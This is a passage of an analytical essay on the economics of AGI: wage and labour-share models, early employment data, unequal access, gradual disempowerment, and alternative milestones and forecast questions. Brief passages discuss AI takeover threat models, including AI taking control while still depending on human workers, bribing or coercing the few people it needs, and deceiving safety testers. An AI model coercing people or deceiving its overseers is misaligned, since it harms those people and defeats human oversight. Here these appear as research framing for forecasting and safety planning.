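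Physical work is the largest remaining obstacle for systems that run on computers. *Five Hinge-Questions* sets out the optimistic case, in which huge numbers of AIs working as engineers design better robots, batteries and power plants as soon as mental work is cheap. People might also spend more of their money on digital goods, which would make physical bottlenecks less important.

The post contrasts this with the view of Zhendong Zheng and Arjun Ramani, who rely on the economist William Baumol's observation that when some industries become much more productive, the others come to dominate spending and hold back overall growth. They argue that electricity and the internet each made some industries about a thousand times as productive, but raised growth in income per person in the richest countries by less than one percentage point. They think AI would do little better unless it quickly led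 to capable robots, cheap energy and fast construction.

AI might design the machines that remove its own bottlenecks, which electricity could not do, so the historical comparison is weaker than it looks. But someone still has to build the robot factories, find the materials, and test the robots around people, and a better design does not shorten every one of those steps. The reply therefore supports the claim that bottlenecks will eventually be removed more strongly than the claim that this will happen within a year or two of AGI.

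People may keep doing some work because the law requires it or customers prefer it. If that work took up 1 percent of today's working hours, the formula would still allow output to grow 100-fold. Bottlenecks of that size would prevent infinite growth, but they would not keep the economy similar to today's.

*Five Hinge-Questions* proposes testing whether any G7 country has three consecutive years of 6 percent growth in income per person before general-purpose robots are common. But three such years raise income by only 19 percent. Even with fixed proportions, machines would need to take over only 16 percent of working hours to produce that gain, and those hours could all come from office work, without robots. A harder test would be whether growth stays that high after machines have taken over most office work.

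## The objection from distribution

Even if growth stayed high after machines took over most office work, the growth figures would not show who received the extra income. Definitions of AGI have the same gap, because they compare "AI" with "humans" as if each were a single party. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most valuable work. Those systems might belong to one company, or they might run free on everybody's phone. AGI would arrive on the same day in either case, and every later milestone could follow in the same order, but most people's lives would be very different.

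Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year. Its labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is 60 percent, so workers receive 60 units and the owners of capital receive 40. AI then doubles output to 200, while the labour share falls to 20 percent. Workers now receive 40 units, a third less than before, and owners receive 160, four times as much. Workers would need at least 30 percent of the larger output to keep their old income.

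But workers can also own capital. If they held a quarter of it, their total income would rise from 70 (60 + 10) to 80 (40 + 40). They would gain if they owned more than a sixth. Taxes matter as much as ownership. A 12.5 percent tax on the owners' 160 would raise 20, enough to restore workers who own nothing to their old income, and a 50 percent tax would raise 80, enough to double it. The same technology, with the same labour share, could therefore leave workers with less income than before or twice as much.

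### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model when wages would fall. They define AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can, and they divide work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises exponentially. New occupations don't protect workers from automation in this model, because Korinek and Suh regard new occupations as new combinations of the same tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging, all of which people did before chatbots existed.

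Wages depend on how scarce workers are compared with machines. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 300 machines, and a machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do. If machines can do half of the tasks, the 300 machines do that half and the 100 workers do the rest. Workers are scarce, so a worker earns more than a machine. If machines can do 75 percent of the tasks, there are four machines for each percent of tasks done by machines and four workers for each percent done by people, so workers are no longer scarce. Above 75 percent, some workers have to take work that machines could also do, and a worker earns only what a machine earns.

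If people save enough to build another 300 machines, the tipping point moves to about 86 percent (600/700), and wages can keep rising longer. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | How fast machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, by about 2 percent a year |
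| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year even though wages have collapsed. Once machines can do every task, no amount of saving prevents the collapse. If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on how fast machines take over the others. With the settings in these simulations, the model's formulas give the fastest long-run wage growth, also 18 percent a year, when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At twice that pace, wage growth falls to zero, and at any faster pace wages collapse.

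These results depend on the model's other assumptions. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even in the business-as-usual scenario. When they instead let machines automate research too, technology improves so fast that wages rise with output. They expect both effects to matter but do not combine them in one model, so it remains unclear whether wages would rise or fall in the long run.

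The model also leaves out differences in ownership. It has one representative household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household gets more of its income from capital and becomes extremely rich. The model can therefore explain a falling labour share, but it cannot show whether anyone becomes poor.

### Wages when computing power can do all essential work

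Restrepo (2025) looks further ahead in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AGI can turn computing power into any kind of useful work, including physical work done through machines, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and feeding people, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality, which doesn't have to increase for the economy to keep growing. He shows that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

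A person's wage then depends on how much computing power it would take to replace that person. If the computing power for an hour of bookkeeping costs $12, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $12 an hour. The wage does not fall to zero, because computing power that does the books cannot do something else. But it stops rising with the economy, and the labour share has a shrinking upper limit:

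Labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Q is the economy's total computing power, and H is the computing power needed to replicate everybody's work. As Q grows without bound and H stays the same, H/Q approaches zero.

Restrepo puts present computing power at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then equal between 80,000 and 8 million times today's computing power. If computing power doubled every seven months, as the stock of AI computing power has done since 2022, it would match them in roughly 10 to 13 years, and the limit on the labour share would then still be 50 percent. This estimate is rough, because a machine may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job. But it suggests that a labour share near zero would come well after AGI, even if computing power grew very fast.

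Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they did not, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, but from a different starting point. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with those in an economy that has no computing power and, in his main model, no other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. The collapse is a fall from today's wage, which is higher because workers have machines to work with. The fall is about 64 percent with the starting values in the simulations.

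A real zone without AGI would also need land, buildings and tools, which many workers do not own. Restrepo concedes that his argument about wages fails if output depends on other scarce resources. He argues that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that people would benefit because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". A landowner does own both, but a tenant might only face a higher rent.

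Some workers can lose even if total wages rise. Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of transition. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, wages for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with that skill could do. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do may enjoy large temporary gains.

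### Human service, ownership and tax

Wages could hold up better than this if customers insist on being served by people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch".

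His example is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a concert or a funeral, where customers are partly paying for the presence of other people. If no amount of computing power would satisfy the customer, Restrepo's first assumption is false for that job, and his upper limit on its wage no longer applies. But whether such work could keep the labour share at 60 percent depends on how much people would spend on it, and 60 percent of national income is a lot to expect priests, judges and musicians to earn.

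A government could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that this could keep wages growing exponentially in their AGI scenarios. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all of its potential output.

Redistribution would sacrifice less. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, favour a wealth tax and a basic income if AI causes mass unemployment. They think the economic system may be more dangerous than AI itself, and they quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI will "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". The income example supports part of their argument, since a modest tax was enough to reverse the workers' loss. But a country whose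 workers lose a third of their income may be unable to collect that tax if the owners and their data centres are abroad.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the four scenarios, concludes that policy should be able to adapt as events unfold. This is sensible, because a temporary collapse in wages would call for a different policy from a permanent one.

### What has happened to jobs so far

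There is no sign yet of a general collapse in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment in this sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

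Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

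Remote work offers another explanation. It makes beginners harder to supervise and train, so employers may prefer experienced staff, and the jobs people can do from home are largely those most exposed to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the effect of remote work remains and most of the effect of AI disappears.

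Several other findings support the same conclusion. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming notes that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis that linked unemployment among young graduates to remote work and not to AI. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in AI-exposed occupations.

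Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure. Without any controls, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for remote work narrowed this gap only to 15 points. Controlling for education instead narrowed it to 9, and controlling for education, remote work and interest rates together narrowed it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The education control may remove some of AI's own effect, because AI seems best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

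The two studies measure slightly different things. One counts young people in work, while the other looks at the junior share of new hires and stops in 2025. Lambert and Schindler explicitly allow that AI may have strong effects on the labour market. The gap widened up to June 2026, which favours the AI explanation because the big shift to remote work came years earlier, though employers may have taken time to notice that their juniors were learning less. Both explanations may be partly right. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the newsletter Forked Lightning, suggests that remote work turned routine office tasks into separate digital pieces that AI could then take over. For now, there is good evidence that young workers in these occupations have fallen behind, but only suggestive evidence that AI is the reason.

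Whatever the cause, the change barely shows in total employment, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. It also differs from the economic models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo, in which wages adjust until everyone has work. In the payroll data, the adjustment came through hiring instead of basic pay, so the loss fell on people who were not hired.

### One capability, several arrival dates

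Access to AI is also unequal, so AGI would arrive at different times for different people. Developers use their systems before anyone else, as OpenAI did with the internal model behind its proposed proof about fluid flow.

The dates below are invented, but they show how a single capability could arrive several times.

| Who can use it | Date |
|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | January 2028 |
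| Selected testers | April 2028 |
| Paying customers | September 2028 |
| Anyone with enough chips, through an open-weight model | September 2029 |
| Most firms in a country with unreliable electricity | 2036 |

Published forecasts refer to different rows of this table. The AI Futures Project's automated coder only needs to be useful inside the leading AI company, so its date belongs in the first row. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI on sale, so that date belongs in the third row. Metaculus requires a public announcement, which could come at any time after the date in the first row. In this example, two of these forecasts could differ by eight months even if the forecasters agreed about the technology.

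A company can also release a model to the public but limit its full cyber functions, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's computers, to selected testers. This gives only the chosen defenders time to repair the weaknesses, so a hospital outside the group depends on somebody else to fix its software.

Such a restriction lasts only until another developer offers the same ability without it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most important case because their developers cannot withdraw them once released. They have generally lagged behind the best closed models, and the lag matters more when progress is fast. If time horizons double every four months, a laboratory a year ahead is three doublings ahead, so its systems can handle tasks eight times as long.

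Differences between countries may last longest. O'Neill and colleagues point out that even some economists who expect AI to have little effect on world output expect it to increase inequality between countries. Workers in poorer countries do much of the insecure, low-status work of preparing data for AI, while a few companies in rich countries capture most of the value. Systems trained on Western data may also work poorly in other languages and cultures. A model might give expert medical advice in English and poor advice in Wolof, and a definition of AGI based on English tests would not reflect the difference.

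### Losing influence without crossing a threshold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system seized power or passed a particular level of ability. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need them as workers and customers. This gives ordinary people influence, because they can strike, leave, or refuse to buy or obey. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests.

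Each step can be reasonable by itself. A company might replace its accountants because AI is cheaper, or a ministry its clerks because AI is faster. Organisations that refuse may lose to those that adopt AI. Those who gain economic power can also use it to shape laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

The income example shows one way this could work. If a government taxes all income at the same rate, workers provide 60 percent of its revenue before the change and 20 percent afterwards. Restrepo, whose model does not include politics, makes a related point. He writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed", which implies that a strike would have little force.

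People without economic power do not necessarily lose political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Norway gets a large part of its public revenue from oil and is still a democracy. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and pensioners live among younger relatives whose work the state still needs. These cases show that laws and elections can protect people who are not economically necessary, but they are weaker evidence about a society in which almost nobody is economically necessary.

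The argument is hard to test because it predicts a slow drift without a date. Researchers could still track parts of that drift by measuring labour's share of income, the share of government revenue that comes from wages, and how many official decisions people still make themselves. A scale of AI capabilities would not include these measures, and all of them could change while AI still met no definition of AGI.

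### When a capability forecast is enough

Forecasters can reply that they set out to predict when machines will be able to do a job, not who will own the machines. Adding predictions about wages, taxes and elections to every forecast would make it harder to check and would mix up technical disagreements with political ones.

This reply is sufficient when a decision depends only on what a system can do. A company that must protect a model's files from theft before the model becomes dangerous needs to know when that will be, and the labour share is irrelevant to its decision. The same is true of a laboratory that wants its safety tests ready before its systems can deceive the testers.

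The reply fails when someone uses the forecast to support a claim about people's lives, such as that AGI will make everyone rich by 2035 or leave most people without work. It also fails for many decisions about education, pensions and tax. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages depend on the speed of automation and the amount of saving, as well as on the final level of capability. A finance ministry that expects AGI in 2032 would also need to know how fast machines will take over work before then and who will own them, and it cannot work out either from the date.

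## Proposals to replace AGI as the milestone

Some critics think AI researchers should stop treating AGI as a target, while others want to replace it with a better milestone. The proposed milestones differ in what they measure, whether anyone could check that they had been reached, and whether they cover deployment, bottlenecks and feedback, or distribution.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Critics often argue both that "AGI" has no definite meaning and that companies and investors profit from it. These claims need separate evidence, because a vague term such as "middle age" may not serve anyone's interests. Precise terms can also serve someone's interests, as the reported $100 billion profit condition would have served Microsoft's.

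Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues make the fullest case against the term's vagueness in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that a shared word creates an "illusion of consensus" among people who would disagree if they spelled out the goal. Vagueness also lets researchers put off deciding which tasks a "general" system should do and how to test it. The paper calls this "generality debt", after technical debt, the shortcuts in software that programmers have to fix later. It lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, from handling many kinds of data to succeeding at tasks absent from training.

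This is good evidence that "AGI" is ambiguous, but the term can still be defined fairly precisely, as METR's definition and the ten-domain test show. The obvious remedy is to state which definition one is using. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that this would work. They still reject it, partly because people usually want AGI to be a single goal for the whole field, and partly because the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage exaggeration however carefully researchers define them.

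They prefer many specific goals. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is vaguer than any definition of AGI, and nobody could predict when it would be achieved.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, also call the term vague, but they are more concerned with whom it serves. They argue that it helps executives avoid accountability while collecting private investment and public money. They also think that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025. The Senate then removed the ban 99 to 1, so those promises have limited influence on legislators. That someone benefits from a forecast is a reason to check it, but does not make it false.

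*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) suggests how vagueness could attract money. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" concerns something so distant and loosely defined that nobody can show the promise has failed. Promoters of a narrow product such as insulin have few excuses if it fails, whereas promoters of AGI can change the date, the definition or the intended use. The paper cites OpenAI's April 2025 funding round, worth up to $40 billion and the largest ever for a private technology start-up.

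The paper is theoretical and does not test whether the promise of AGI caused the investment. Investors were also buying part of a business with fast-growing sales. Planned Obsolescence gives the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as about $30.5 billion in December 2025, up from between $4.5 billion and $6.4 billion a year earlier. A test would compare companies that promised AGI with companies that had similar sales but did not promise it.

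A vague goal can still help people plan. Even Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow that strong agreement on one goal may be crucial in some circumstances, such as the response to climate change. A town can start building defences against "a serious flood" before anyone agrees on the depth, but its insurer needs an exact depth to decide who gets paid. Similarly, "AGI" may be clear enough for a government deciding whether to prepare, but it is too vague for anyone who wants to know whether a forecast came true.

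### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that avoids the word "intelligence". It would be reached when a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots they depend on, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

At first the systems would only have to stay switched on, which means repairing buildings and power lines and replacing worn-out parts. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres for them. Eventually they would run short of some material and have to invent a substitute.

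The self-sufficiency milestone covers deployment and physical bottlenecks as well as capability. An AI might be able to run every power station and still not be self-sufficient, because people do the maintenance and nobody has built the robots to replace them. Cotra counts the inclusion of deployment as an advantage. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she doubts regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. The milestone does not measure who gains from AI.

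Cotra chose self-sufficient AI as the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she warns that AI might take control while still relying on people for physical work, so safety measures are needed before this milestone. In January 2026, she thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

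Directly testing whether AI and robots could manage without people would require removing everyone, which isn't feasible. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and no one knows how replaceable the remaining human workers are.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A longer sequence in Planned Obsolescence uses three thresholds, based on what would happen to an industry if its people or its machines disappeared:

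- Adequacy: the machines can produce something without people, however little.
- Parity: losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left.

Chess has reached supremacy, because a person who works with a strong program can only make it play worse. Farming has not even reached adequacy, because without people, tractors stand still and output falls by 100 percent. Cotra thinks output would probably fall by well over 90 percent without machines. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because farming depends on both people and machines.

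Parity cannot come before adequacy. Before adequacy, losing the people would end all of an industry's output, and losing the machines could not do more than that. But the two could arrive together. If robots could produce a tenth of today's harvest unaided, farming would reach both, because losing the people would cut the harvest by 90 percent and losing the machines would cut it by more. An industry can therefore be at parity while it still needs people for most of its output.

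Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as companies installed AI and built enough robots. The AI Futures Project also expects research to come first. Adequacy in production roughly amounts to self-sufficient AI.

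The sequence handles bottlenecks well, since an industry stays below adequacy if even one essential task still requires humans, but it is harder to check. Cotra points out that no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it, so adequacy may pass unnoticed. A company could run a smaller trial by giving AI agents a fixed supply of chips and not letting its staff help them for a month.

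### Timothy Lee's objections

Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about the physical world.

Lee doubts that robots are close to matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Robots also have to be cheap to repair, since one whose elbow motor fails every week is not much use even if it can do the job. Six years ago he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still are not.

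He also expects the last 1 percent of many jobs to need a person on site. A mine in Chile might need someone there for one awkward task, and such cases add up across the economy. Much knowledge is also unwritten. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. She argues that companies would profit from training AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks that superintelligent systems might invent tiny self-replicating machines instead of relying on today's robots.

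Much of the dispute is about how many robots are needed. Manufacturers make roughly 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year for ten years and no robot wore out, there would be about 20 million. That might be enough for Cotra, who speaks of millions of bodies, but Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion, and he would expect many of the 20 million to be broken.

They largely agree on what to watch, including the cost, number and dexterity of humanoid robots. Cotra also wants someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people AI still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions. This count seems a better milestone than full self-sufficiency because researchers could estimate it now and track its decline. It would also matter well before it reached zero, since an AI that needed only a thousand people might be able to bribe or coerce them.

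### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is general, want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system qualifies if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure a system by how fast it acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good goal must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject the definition in OpenAI's charter because testers would face an ever-growing set of tasks. Their own definition has much the same problem. "Any task" includes at least as many tasks as "most economically valuable work", and measuring how fast a system learns them does not reduce the number. If one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and welding in a month, and another does the reverse, a tester has to decide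 which skill matters more. The definition does not settle this because they leave "utility" undefined.

Learning speed is still worth measuring because it affects deployment. If AI often has to learn unusual cases inside real organisations, as Narayanan argues in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a system that learned a firm's habits in a week could spread much faster. The measure does not show whether firms would deploy the system, or who would gain if they did.

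### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for particular dangers, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. They also describe the safeguards that each company intends to have in place when a model crosses a threshold.

These thresholds measure capability, not adoption by ordinary firms. That omission matters little for misuse, because one user can do the damage. Testers can check some of the thresholds fairly directly, for example by giving beginners a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one and comparing those who have AI with those who do not.

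Forecasters already use such thresholds. In December 2024, Cotra answered a survey that included four questions about the risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and she judged that she had done fine on them. But companies write the thresholds, usually decide whether their own models have crossed them, and can change them. OpenAI, for instance, stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. A forecast should therefore use the threshold's wording as of a stated date and name an outside judge. Even then, the answer may not be clear. METR's verdict on Anthropic's early-warning threshold, for example, was cautious.

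### Separate forecasts with conditions attached

Forecasters can also keep several milestones and date each one separately, following the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* does this for one person's work. One task is to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, with a result good enough that the writer would want to use it. The writer gives AI a 10 percent chance of doing all of this by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by mid-2028. These dates are for the task and don't predict when the writer would lose the job.

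Conditional probabilities show how one forecast depends on another. For the end of 2026, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance to nearly full automation of AI research and a 5 percent chance to AI that outperforms the top human experts in every domain. The chance of both cannot exceed 5 percent, so if AI research is nearly fully automated by then, her chance that AI also outperforms the top experts in every domain is at most 50 percent (0.05/0.10).

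Two people can give the same forecast for an outcome but disagree about what will happen before it, and this disagreement stays hidden unless they also give conditional probabilities. Suppose both give an 8 percent chance that AI will transform office work by 2035, and both think this requires a certain capability by 2030. One gives the capability an 80 percent chance of arriving in time, and transformation a 10 percent chance if it does. The other gives the capability a 20 percent chance, and transformation a 40 percent chance if it arrives.

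Forecasts also need earlier checkpoints. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" as a falsifiable claim and gives it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. It also calls Anthropic's lack of intermediate predictions unfortunate, since these would have let people judge the forecast sooner.

### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

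A checkable question can still be a bad one. For example, the answer to "Will an AI write a published book?" has been "yes" since 1984, when a publisher released a book of mostly nonsensical prose by a computer program called Racter. The questions below are meant to set standards that a stunt could not meet. Their thresholds are illustrative.

| Subject | Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
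| Capability | By 31 December 2030, will one AI system do at least 90 of 100 month-long screen-based projects as well as the median of three experienced professionals, at no greater cost and with no more help? | Independent testers choose projects from 50 occupations in 2027 and keep them secret. Judges do not know who did the work |
| Feedback | By the end of 2028, will a leading AI company be improving its models at least four times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025? | Outside reviewers use the company's data, as METR did at Anthropic |
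| Danger | By the end of 2028, will beginners with AI succeed at a harmless substitute for weapons work at least twice as often as beginners without it? | A government institute runs a randomised trial |
| Physical work | Will manufacturers sell more than 200,000 humanoid robots in 2030? | Sales figures |
| Deployment | In late 2032, will American workers use AI for at least a quarter of their working hours? | A survey with the same method as the 2024 study that found 0.5 to 3.5 percent |
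| Impact | Will American output per hour worked grow by at least 4 percent a year on average from 2031 to 2035? | Official statistics |
| Access | By the end of 2031, will a model that anyone can download pass the capability test? | The same testers |
| Who benefits | From 2025 to 2035, will the real income of the median American household, after taxes and benefits, grow at least as fast as real output per person? | Official statistics |

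The capability test would be expensive but possible. Having three professionals work for a month on each of 100 projects would cost about $3 million, at $10,000 per person. If nobody funded the test, the question should be void, because resolving it "no" would treat a lack of funding as a lack of capability. The robot threshold is slightly above the 160,000 a year that manufacturers would reach in 2030 if they made 10,000 in 2026 and doubled production every year.

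Forecasters should answer the deployment question twice, first assuming that a system passes the capability test by the end of 2030 and then assuming that none does. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view might give similar answers, while someone who expects AI to work like a new employee would give very different ones. Only the answer whose assumption turns out to be true can be scored.

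The question about who benefits uses household income because wages leave out taxes, benefits and income from property. It compares that income with output so that a small gain for most people does not count as an equal share of a large increase in output. If the median household were like the workers in the earlier example who owned a quarter of the capital, its income would rise 14 percent while output doubled, and the answer would be no.
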